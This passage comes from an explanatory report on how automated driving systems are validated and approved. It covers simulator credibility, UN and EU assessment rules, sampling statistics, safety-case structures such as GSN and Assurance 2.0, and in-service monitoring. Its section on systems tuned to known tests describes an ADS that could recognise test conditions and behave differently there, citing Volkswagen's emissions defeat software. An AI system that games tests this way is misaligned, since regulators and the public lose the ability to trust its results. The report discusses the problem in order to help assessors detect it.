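| | No contact on the track | Contact on the track |
|---|---|---|
| No contact in the simulator | 88 | 4 |
| Contact in the simulator | 2 | 6 |

The verdicts agree in 94 of the 100 scenarios, yet the simulator missed four of the ten real collisions.

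About three quarters of the studies in the review try to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, other road users and sensor data more realistic. Nearly all report some measurement or validation, but only 61 of the 235 use measures from more than one of four families: sensor data, ADS behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. A simulated image can look like a photograph and still make the ADS brake half a second later than it would on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that reducing one discrepancy does not establish that simulated and physical verdicts agree.

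They also do not assume that more physical equipment makes the evidence stronger. Results from a scale model, for instance, do not automatically apply to a full-size vehicle. The rig in the truck study may be suitable for testing how glare affects a camera, but it could not be used to measure how far a loaded truck rolls before it stops.

The review also distinguishes the real-world data that researchers use to build a simulation from the data they use to evaluate it. If a manufacturer adjusts its tyre model until the simulator reproduces 20 braking tests, agreement with those tests is expected. The manufacturer needs other braking tests to find out whether the model is right.

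The same reasoning applies to the number of simulated runs, because runs that share a modelling error are not independent evidence. Suppose a simulator uses a braking deceleration of 6 m/s² on a wet road, which is enough to avoid a collision in the earlier cut-in with a gap of 13 metres and a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the real road allows only 5 m/s², the ADS vehicle hits the other car at 8 km/h. A manufacturer could run 3,000 wet cut-ins without a failure and conclude from the zero-failure formula that the failure probability is below 0.001, but that conclusion would hold only for the simulated road. A single braking test on a wet track would expose the error. A second simulator would also help if its developers had used different tyre data.

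### What the UN texts require of simulation

The UN rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that their simulation toolchains, track tests and real-world tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's account of the January draft. A toolchain is the simulator and the models and programs connected to it. A proposed amendment to the Global Technical Regulation added a paragraph on this subject two weeks before the vote in June 2026. According to UNECE's summary, the manufacturer would have to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations.

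The draft guidance document on the UN texts covers frameworks for assessing the credibility of simulation and approaches to confirmatory testing. UNECE says the document explains the texts and gives examples but adds no obligations. It can therefore help an assessor recognise a well-validated toolchain, but a manufacturer may use another method.

The drafters are also considering simulation as an optional alternative to physical tests in other vehicle regulations, and most participants in a May 2026 workshop wanted to base this on the ADS rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and audit skills among the matters they still had to agree on. Later feedback, summarised by UNECE, still listed credibility levels and safety margins as unresolved, along with the qualifications of authorities and technical services. An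 assessor would need these to decide whether an average error of 0.4 metres is acceptable.

In October 2026, the European Commission presented an outlook on simulation, track and road testing for the next phase of the ADS rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, questions that need further consideration include how to test the suitability of a safety case and how to generate evidence. The outlook also identifies items the original versions did not address and improvements that came up while experts were drafting the guidance.

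At the same session, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the section on assessment. Until the drafters resolve this, two authorities may check the same requirement in different ways, or one may not check it at all. Authorities and manufacturers can exchange practices and interpretations at a new UN workshop, which first met on 15 October.

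### How authorities check the evidence

An authority cannot repeat everything the manufacturer has done, so it starts by auditing the documents. Under the UN texts, regulators audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In the EU, the manufacturer may keep confidential analyses on its own premises, but it must let the authority inspect them there and must keep them for ten years after production ends.

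The EU assessor then makes spot checks to establish whether the safety argument is understandable and logical, whether the functions of the ADS implement it, and whether the manufacturer's validation plans are robust and complete. For example, the assessor might pick one hazard from the analysis, such as a frozen camera image, and trace it to the test requirement, the test result and the software version.

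The authority must also have some physical tests carried out, but the guidance lets it decide how extensive they are. The EU regulation requires the authority to conduct or witness "at least" the listed tests that belong to the ODD. Ciuffo and colleagues interpret this more loosely, with the manufacturer carrying out most of the listed tests and the authority selecting some to conduct or witness. If authorities follow the guidance, fewer results will have an outside witness than the wording of the regulation suggests. The guidance is not binding, and the regulation prevails where they conflict. A manufacturer must also provide evidence that its ADS obeys the traffic rules of every member state in the ODD, but the authority does not have to test it in each of them.

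For Regulation No. 185, the European Commission proposed in April 2026 that the assessor consider the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case when choosing confirmatory tests. Suppose the safety case for the reversing truck claims that the camera detects a person anywhere behind the truck throughout the day. The assessor could test that claim where it seems weakest by placing a crouching dummy in the far corner of the monitored area under low sun.

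The tests may be inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, because the manufacturer promises different behavior in each case. Inside the ODD, the truck function has to work, and the assessor can check its performance at noon. At the boundary, it has to detect that conditions are changing, and the assessor can check this as daylight fades. At night, which is outside the ODD, the function should not start. If it parked the truck perfectly in a night test, the result would still be a failure, because the function would have operated in conditions for which the manufacturer has no evidence.

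The assessor may run confirmatory tests in simulation, but UNECE notes that these should stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. If the manufacturer has validated the simulator only for daylight, the assessor would need the real truck for the test at night.

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, proposed further details in April. An assessor who notices a missing scenario could ask the manufacturer for more evidence, or vary the initial conditions and parameter ranges of existing tests. The varied tests should allow comparison with the manufacturer's original results or with the system's expected behaviour. SAE also wanted to describe confirmatory tests as checking whether the manufacturer's testing is "accurate" instead of "trustworthy", except for real-world tests that nobody can replicate precisely. Accuracy is a narrower claim than trustworthiness,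 so a few tests can come closer to establishing it.

### What a small sample can reveal

Suppose the assessor chooses 20 of the manufacturer's results at random and repeats the tests. The chance of finding at least one wrong result depends on the share p of all results that are wrong:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰

| Share of results that are wrong | Chance that 20 repeated tests reveal it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
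| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 88% |

If all 20 results agree, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of the manufacturer's results are wrong. That is enough to rule out widespread errors or fabrication, but 14% is far above the failure rates that matter for safety.

The assessor can learn more by comparing measurements instead of pass/fail verdicts. If the manufacturer reports a smallest gap of 3.3 metres and the assessor measures 3.0, both record a pass. But the 0.3-metre difference would be the first sign that the simulator overestimates the gap, as in the earlier example, and after five such tests the pattern would be clear. A few physical tests can expose this kind of error because it affects every one of the thousands of simulated runs.

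An assessor is more likely to find a defect with tests aimed at weak points than with tests chosen at random. However, the 14% limit does not apply to the aimed tests, because it assumes random choice. An assessor who wants both to look for weak points and to apply the limit has to keep the two sets of tests separate.

A small sample is harder to interpret when the ADS does not always respond in the same way. Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that end-to-end systems raise reproducibility problems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Repeated simulator runs can also give different outcomes. A single pass or failure is then weak evidence, so the assessor has to compare failure frequencies. If a manufacturer claims one failure in 100 runs and the assessor sees two in 20, the claim is doubtful, because a system with the claimed failure rate would fail at least twice in fewer than 2% of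 20-run samples.

### Systems tuned to known tests

A manufacturer that knows the tests in advance can improve its results without making the vehicle equally safe elsewhere. This can be deliberate. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. An ADS could recognise a test from many clues, such as the coordinates of the test track or the appearance of a standard soft dummy.

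Engineers can also tune a system to a test without intending to deceive anyone. When a vehicle fails, they change the software until it passes, and they may add recordings of the failed run to the training data. After many rounds, the system may have learned the dummy's clothing and walking speed instead of how to recognise pedestrians. The manufacturer's results would be accurate, repeatable and fully documented, but they would not support a claim about pedestrians in general.

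An assessor can look for tuning by comparing a vehicle's results on the published tests with its results on new, equally difficult variations. Suppose a vehicle passes all 50 published tests but fails 8 of 50 new ones. If the eight failures were distributed at random among the 100 tests, the chance that all of them would be in the new set would be about 0.3%. With only five new tests, a vehicle that fails 16% of them on average would have a 42% chance of passing all five, and the assessor would then miss the tuning.

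The new variations also have to change something the system could have been tuned to. Moving the dummy from 25 metres to 24 would hardly affect a system that has learned what the dummy looks like, but a different coat or an unusual gait might. If the vehicle fails, the assessor should check whether the variation was no harder than the published test, since a dark coat at dusk would be difficult for an untuned system too.

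Random parameter values and secret scenarios make it harder to tune a vehicle to the test, but a secret scenario loses its value once the authority explains why a vehicle failed it. Engineers will use the explanation to change the software, so the assessor will need a different test for the next version.

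## From test results to a safety argument

A manufacturer applying for approval may have hundreds of thousands of test results. The assessor has to determine which requirement each result supports, and whether the results together justify allowing the vehicle on the road. A list sorted by date would show neither, so the manufacturer has to organise the results so that an outsider can follow them.

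### A matrix for each requirement

For a specific requirement, Op den Camp and de Gelder recommend a complete matrix of the tests, with one row per test case. Each row gives the result, the reference to compare it with, and the verdict. A small matrix for the minimum following distance in Regulation No. 157 might look like this:

| Test | Conditions | Required distance | Measured distance | Verdict |
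|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steady 20 km/h behind a car, dry, day | 6.7 m | 8.1 m | Pass |
| 2 | Steady 50 km/h behind a car, dry, day | 20.8 m | 23.0 m | Pass |
| 3 | Steady 50 km/h behind a lorry, wet, day | 20.8 m | 21.0 m | Unclear |
| 4 | Car ahead accelerates from 30 to 60 km/h, dry, day | 22.0 m | 20.1 m | Fail |
| 5 | Stop-and-go traffic behind a car, dry, night | 2.0 m | 2.6 m | Pass |

Both distances are for the moment in each run when the vehicle had the least room to spare. In test 4 that moment came at 52 km/h, when the vehicle was 1.9 metres too close. The result of test 3 is unclear because its margin of 0.2 metres is within the measurement error.

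The manufacturer will presumably correct the software and repeat test 4. It should add the new result as a sixth row and keep the failed one. If it deleted the failed result, the assessor would have no reason to ask whether the correction had also changed the vehicle's behaviour in the other four tests.

The manufacturer also has to explain how it compiled the matrix and how well the tests cover the ODD, because the verdicts do not show whether it chose the right tests. Suppose the ODD includes following cars, lorries and motorcycles, on dry and wet roads, by day and by night, which makes 12 combinations. The five tests cover only three of them, and none includes a motorcycle. If the scenarios came from a shared database, the manufacturer should also record how it searched, because contributors keep adding scenarios and the same search may return a different list a year later. The SYNERGIES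 project is developing tools that save enough information to reconstruct a search.

A matrix can also record failures that happened to have no consequences, as HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport, recommends. If an ADS overlooks a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement, a tester who looks only for collisions will record a pass. If one in 50 overlooked pedestrians steps into the vehicle's path, testers who record every missed detection will need, on average, about a fiftieth as many tests to discover the defect as testers who record only collisions.

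### Requirements that need more than a matrix

For a general requirement, such as avoiding foreseeable and preventable collisions, the verdicts depend on decisions the manufacturer made before testing. A matrix with 5,000 passes provides little evidence of safety if the manufacturer excluded the difficult scenarios as unforeseeable. The manufacturer therefore has to justify those decisions in a separate argument.

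Someone also has to combine the individual verdicts into one decision. HORIBA MIRA would base that decision on the quality of the coverage, the share of scenarios with acceptable performance, the realism of each kind of test, and the remaining risk in the failed scenarios. An ADS that fails 1% of its scenarios might be acceptable if the failures are harsh but harmless braking in rare situations, and unacceptable if they are collisions with cyclists. Policy-makers have to judge whether the resulting level of statistical confidence is high enough.

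Soft requirements, such as the duty to aim for stable motion in the lane, have no reference to put in the matrix, so the manufacturer describes the vehicle's responses instead. Expert judgement could supply a reference. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method by Tejada and colleagues in which expert assessors ride along and record how well they think a human is driving. The researchers express driving behaviour in formulas and look for the range of values the experts accept. So far they have tried this only for keeping a distance on motorways. Applying it to many scenarios would take much more work, because countries differ in what they accept as competent driving.

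### The argument as a tree

The safety case links these matrices and much other documentation to the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft Global Technical Regulation by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the regulation's "center of gravity".

Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly proposed in his doctoral thesis at the University of York in 1998. In GSN, a goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how the claims below it support the claim above. Context elements state the conditions under which a claim applies, and solutions refer to evidence such as a test matrix. A small diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning it still needs support.

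Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, give an example for automated lorries that drive between logistics centres. In outline, the tree looks like this:

- Goal: The vehicle causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD.
  - Context: The ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall.
  - Strategy: Show that the vehicle monitors its ODD and responds when it leaves it.
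    - Goal: The vehicle classifies the current conditions correctly.
      - Strategy: Consider each relevant condition separately.
        - Goal: The vehicle determines the type of road correctly.
        - Goal: The vehicle determines the snowfall correctly.
    - Goal: The vehicle recognises from these conditions that it has left the ODD.
      - Solution: Evidence for this claim.
    - Goal: The vehicle then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre.
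      - Solution: Evidence for this claim.

An assessor can start at any goal and ask whether the goals below it are enough to support it. In this example, the engineers began with a general template that lacked the goal about the manoeuvre. A lorry that recognised heavy snow and kept driving would have satisfied the template. This gap is fairly easy to notice in the tree, but in a long report it could be overlooked if the missing step fell between two chapters by different teams.

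A well-organised GSN tree can still contain false claims. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that GSN gives little guidance on whether the evidence is sufficient, and that engineers sometimes draw the tree to document decisions they have already made.

### Separate arguments for separate questions

A complete tree for an ADS has far more branches, many of which concern the manufacturer, the law or the quality of the evidence rather than the vehicle's behaviour. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem et al., 2025) proposes a structure that separates these subjects. The structure is based on the literature and on the team's experience of writing and assessing safety cases. Contributors included people from the lorry maker MAN and the testing organisation TÜV SÜD.

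| Argument | What the manufacturer has to show | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its ODD | Hazards, safety measures, test results |
| Process | The organisation is able to develop and maintain such a vehicle | Safety training, reviews of whether staff follow the procedures |
| Compliance | The development meets the law | Legal clauses translated into engineering requirements |
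| Conformity | The development follows suitable standards | Reasons for choosing each standard |
| Context | An outsider has the information needed to follow the rest | ODD, system description, definitions of terms |
| Soundness | The manufacturer has dealt with doubts about the argument itself | Independent reviews, objections and replies |

In the product argument, the manufacturer uses two kinds of acceptance criteria. Scenario-based criteria limit the risk in situations such as cut-ins, while global criteria apply to the vehicle's overall record, whatever the cause of the harm. An ADS could meet its limit in every listed scenario and still have too many accidents in situations missing from the list. A global criterion would reveal this, but only after a great deal of driving.

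The arguments about law and standards support the process argument. Loba and colleagues separate them because a manufacturer has to justify its choice of standards, some of which compete.

The structure also separates arguments about risk from arguments about confidence. A risk argument should contain only claims that help explain how the manufacturer prevents or reduces harm, such as the claim that the vehicle brakes within 1.3 seconds when the camera image freezes. Evidence that a laboratory calibrated the stopwatch belongs in a confidence argument, because calibration doesn't change how quickly the vehicle brakes. If a manufacturer mixes the two, 40 pages about instruments and qualifications can make a hazard look well controlled when only one weak test concerns the hazard itself. Readers can also miss a serious doubt about that test among dozens of claims about braking.

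To keep the two connected, engineers mark the places in the risk argument where the reader has to trust something and attach a separate confidence argument to each. The soundness argument then explains why the manufacturer chose those places and why the remaining doubt is acceptable. How to add up many small doubts is an open problem. Loba and colleagues mention one proposal for calculating how uncertainty spreads through a GSN tree, but they define an argument as sound when experts judge that the manufacturer has reduced the uncertainty enough.

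The researchers applied the structure in a German project on automated lorries and published its main principles, though not the full tree. Their work shows that the structure is usable, but not that assessors who use it find more errors. Showing that would require giving assessors the same flawed safety case with and without the structure.

### Writing the argument before the tests

Manufacturers have traditionally assembled the safety case at the end of development, and Loba and colleagues find that this is still common in the car industry. By then, the manufacturer can mostly use only the evidence it already has. If the safety case for the lorries needs test results from heavy snow and winter testing has ended, the manufacturer must delay the release or argue that the lorries are safe without those results.

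In their 2026 paper, Loba and colleagues recommend developing the safety argument alongside the system, in three stages adopted from Kelly. Engineers produce a preliminary version after defining and reviewing the requirements, an interim version after the initial design and first validation, and a version with complete evidence before the vehicle enters service. At first, most goals in the argument are undeveloped, and engineers can use each one to identify which test requirement or analysis is still missing.

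The engineers start from a general template and adapt it in many small revisions. They replace placeholders with details of their own vehicle, remove branches that do not apply and add ones that the template lacks. If a missing branch would matter for other vehicles, as with the minimal risk manoeuvre, they add it to the template too. This work can also change the vehicle's design. For example, a team that cannot think of convincing evidence for a claim about heavy snow may decide to improve the sensors or restrict the ODD while either change is still inexpensive.

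### Counterarguments in Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, another method for writing safety cases, which adds defeaters and side claims to the usual claims, arguments and evidence. A defeater is a reason a claim might be false, and the manufacturer must refute it or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. A side claim justifies a step in the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues build their framework on this method. They replace the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with a more tangible one, that the vehicle meets all its requirements. This replacement is valid only if the requirements are complete and correct, so they add that as a side claim. They then divide the case into requirements engineering, verification and validation, and the time after release, which together contain 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling. For each stage,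 the manufacturer shows that it had suitable people, tools, methods, materials and working conditions, and that it had checked each of these. That makes at least 150 parts, so the researchers record them in spreadsheets and plan to generate the diagrams automatically.

They filled in some of these spreadsheets for an end-to-end driving system from the British company Wayve, where one of them works. For test planning, the evidence includes the test manager's CV, and the check on it is a report on whether the manager is suitably qualified and experienced. Such records help an auditor establish who was responsible for what, but they provide very little evidence about whether the vehicle stops for a pedestrian. The published examples contain no driving results.

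Chen and colleagues' framework, whose coverage of safety arguments they describe as exhaustive, makes it harder to forget a stage of development. But a manufacturer could fill in all 150 parts and still overlook a hazard. The side claim that the requirements are complete and correct would then be false, even if the records were good.

### The inference premise by premise

Whatever notation a manufacturer uses, the part of its argument that rests on tests has roughly this form:

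1. A vehicle that meets the safety requirements is acceptably safe.
2. The test requirements capture the safety requirements.
3. The tests cover the test requirements.
4. The test results are valid.
5. The results meet the acceptance criteria, so the vehicle is acceptably safe.

If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four premises, their confidence that all four are true may be as low as 80%. If any premise is false, the vehicle may still be safe, but the argument no longer gives the assessor a reason to believe that it is.

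Unknown hazards are the main threat to the first premise, because nobody can write a requirement for a hazard they haven't thought of. A manufacturer can argue that its list of hazards need not be complete if it can show that the missing ones are rare. Suppose its vehicles drive 100,000 representative hours on public roads, and reviewers find no hazardous situation that was missing from the list. Such situations then occur fewer than three times per 100,000 hours, with 95% confidence, by the rule of thumb for failure-free tests. This is useful evidence, but a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive 300 hours a year could still meet up to 90 such situations in that time. The reviewers may also have seen a hazardous situation without recognising it.

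Simple mistakes, such as leaving out part of a clause, can make the second premise false. A lenient interpretation is harder to detect, since legal texts can often be read in several ways and the manufacturer benefits from the reading that its vehicle can satisfy. Courts have so far given little guidance, as Loba and colleagues note. The best way for the manufacturer to address this is to record every interpretation in the safety case and show it to the authority before testing. It could also have two teams independently derive test requirements from the same clause. If their lists differ, the clause probably needs discussion. If the lists match, both teams may still have made the same mistaken assumption.

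The third premise generalizes from a limited number of tests to all the situations the vehicle will meet. Layer tests require a further inference, since layers that pass separately can fail together. Random sampling partly justifies the first generalization because it supports a claim about untested scenarios from the same traffic, but traffic in another town may differ. HORIBA MIRA therefore wants the safety case to name the routes or area where the vehicle will operate, in addition to its ODD. Under this proposal, a manufacturer could not test a low-speed shuttle only in Greenwich and Coventry and then obtain approval for a route in Milton Keynes. Much of the complete-system testing would take place on the deployment route, and the operator would submit its own safety case report for the deployment. This makes the premise easier to defend but adds work for each new town.

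The main objection to the fourth premise is that a single simulator error may affect thousands of results. The best way to answer it is to have someone outside the manufacturer run a few physical tests.

### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want to reach a particular conclusion, and this preference can weaken every premise at once. Even an honest team with 10,000 daytime tests and 50 at night may be tempted to describe darkness as a minor variation.

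Loba and colleagues cite a warning by Hobbs and colleagues that engineers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. They connect this bias with the loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that those who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

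Defeaters are meant to counter confirmation bias by making people look for reasons they might be wrong. For the claim that an ADS recognises pedestrians at dusk, a defeater might be that all the test dummies wore the same coat. The manufacturer would have to repeat some tests with other clothing or openly accept the doubt. But a team can choose defeaters it already knows how to refute. An independent reviewer would have less reason to avoid the difficult ones. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the unsolved practical problems of Assurance 2.0, and the sample spreadsheets in their paper have columns for claims, evidence and checks but none for defeaters.

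### Evidence that expires

Even if all four premises are true on the day of approval, a software update may change the vehicle a week later. If test results applied only to the software version tested, each monthly update would invalidate the manufacturer's safety case.

The usual answer is an impact analysis, in which engineers follow the recorded links from the changed part to the claims that depend on it. If a manufacturer changes only the perception software of an ADS with separate layers, the analysis might look like this:

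| Evidence | Status after the update |
|---|---|
| Brake tests with a prepared braking command | Still valid |
| Planning tests with a prepared list of objects | Valid if the new perception errors stay within the range tested |
| Replays of recorded sensor data | Repeat with the new software |
| Track tests of the whole vehicle | Repeat those in which perception matters |
| Failure-free hours on public roads | Apply to the old version only |

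The analysis can be wrong if the engineers don't know about a dependency. For example, the second row would be wrong if the new perception software slowed down a computer that it shares with the planning software.

An end-to-end system has no such links to follow, because retraining its network can change any part of its behaviour. The manufacturer can repeat the simulated tests instead. A thousand simulators could run the 120,000 cut-ins from the earlier example in about 20 minutes. The manufacturer cannot speed up track tests this way, so it has to choose a few and justify the choice again for each version.

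Evidence can also become outdated when the software stays the same. Op den Camp and de Gelder mention new mobility devices and changes in how other road users behave as possible causes. An ADS that passed every test with bicycles may not have been tested with an electric scooter travelling at 25 km/h. New laws or standards can also make a safety case outdated.

### Using the road to test the premises

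In-service monitoring is meant to reveal when the argument has stopped being true, or never was. Each premise predicts something about what the vehicles will do on the road:

| Premise | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The requirements are sufficient | Someone comes to harm although the vehicle met every requirement |
| The test requirements capture them | A vehicle that passed its tests breaks the clause behind them |
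| The tests cover the test requirements | Vehicles meet situations that the tests left out |
| The results are valid | A vehicle responds differently on the road than in the same scenario in a test |

To notice such observations early, a manufacturer can attach safety performance indicators to particular claims. An indicator is a measured value with a threshold. In the lorry example, one indicator is how often the vehicle fails to detect heavy snowfall, and another is how often a minimal risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a safe condition.

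Suppose the manufacturer claims that the lorries fail to detect heavy snowfall at most once in 1,000 cases. In the first winter, the fleet drives into heavy snow 2,000 times and fails to detect it seven times. If the claim were true, the chance of seven or more failures would be about 0.5%, so the manufacturer should doubt the claim. Counting the failures requires an outside source such as weather records, because a lorry that doesn't detect the snow won't record it.

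Loba and colleagues describe several possible responses to a threshold violation. The manufacturer may have set the threshold badly and can correct it. If the risk is higher than the manufacturer thought, it has to change the sensors or the ODD and revise the argument. They expect many violations soon after a vehicle's launch, some of which will require only new thresholds. The manufacturer will be tempted to raise a threshold without good reason, because that is much cheaper than replacing a sensor. It could reduce the temptation by stating before the launch what evidence would justify a higher threshold, and by having someone outside the development team approve the change.

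According to Connected Automated Driving, the January draft of the UN rules requires manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities and to equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data. HORIBA MIRA also uses monitoring to check the assumptions in the safety case, followed by one phase for remedies and another for changes to the vehicle or service. Monitoring methods are still developing, and CERTAIN, an EU project that runs until 2028, is working on ways to detect unexpected responses and unknown scenarios in daily traffic.

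Monitoring exposes the public to the hazard while the manufacturer collects the data. It is therefore better for testing claims about frequent events, such as missed snowfall or hard braking, than claims about deaths. A manufacturer can limit the exposure by starting with a small fleet.

### What practitioners report

The methods in the literature may differ from what companies do. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners from nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Belgium. Most of the companies were large vehicle manufacturers. The participants included testers, engineers, managers and a researcher, with 2 to 12 years of experience with automated driving. The interviews lasted 45 to 75 minutes and covered how the participants test, what makes testing difficult and how they expect it to change.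 The researchers coded the transcripts without a fixed list of themes and grouped similar statements.

Participants decide what evidence they need based on the function, the requirements, the ODD and the maturity of the system. They then combine simulation with tests on hardware, tracks and public roads, without following one standard sequence. When the figures alone are not enough to decide whether to move on, two participants rely partly on engineering experience. Limited time and equipment also affect how much participants test, and can lead a team to accept known limitations.

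For release decisions, participants mentioned collision avoidance, coverage, certification tests, comparisons with human drivers, and mileage without surprises. One described releasing a system in stages with a mileage target for each, while another found it hard to say how many miles are enough. The paper reports that only one participant used GSN, and that participant added that the top-level question of what is "safe enough" remains difficult even with a structured argument. Structured arguments may be more common than this suggests, because the researchers recruited people who work on testing, and other staff may handle the safety case.

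Song and colleagues identified 13 difficulties with choosing scenarios, making simulation realistic, executing tests and deciding that testing is sufficient. Several bear directly on the premises. One participant reported that a model can behave differently after developers compress and convert it for the vehicle's computer, so results for the original model may not be valid for the version that drives the car. Another described occasional critical failures that testers cannot reproduce under the same conditions, which makes it hard to show that a correction has removed them. A third had trouble obtaining complete logs from vehicles abroad, partly because of restrictions on moving data across borders. Without those logs, a manufacturer cannot properly monitor its claims.

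Participants named practical ways to collect more scenarios, make simulation more realistic and transfer data faster. They reported no generally effective solution for failures that testers cannot reproduce, whole-system acceptance criteria, or safety arguments about learned software. More tests alone would not solve the last two problems, because the difficulty is deciding what the results justify.

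Nine interviews cannot show how common any practice is. Song and colleagues knew or had worked with most of the participants' companies, and they relied on the participants' own accounts without inspecting test records. New themes became rare in the later interviews, which suggests that the study captured the main concerns of this group, but companies that declined or never saw the invitation may work differently. The researchers turned the findings into a six-stage process, which no industrial project has yet tried from start to finish. It starts with the claims a manufacturer wants to support and uses data from the road in later tests.
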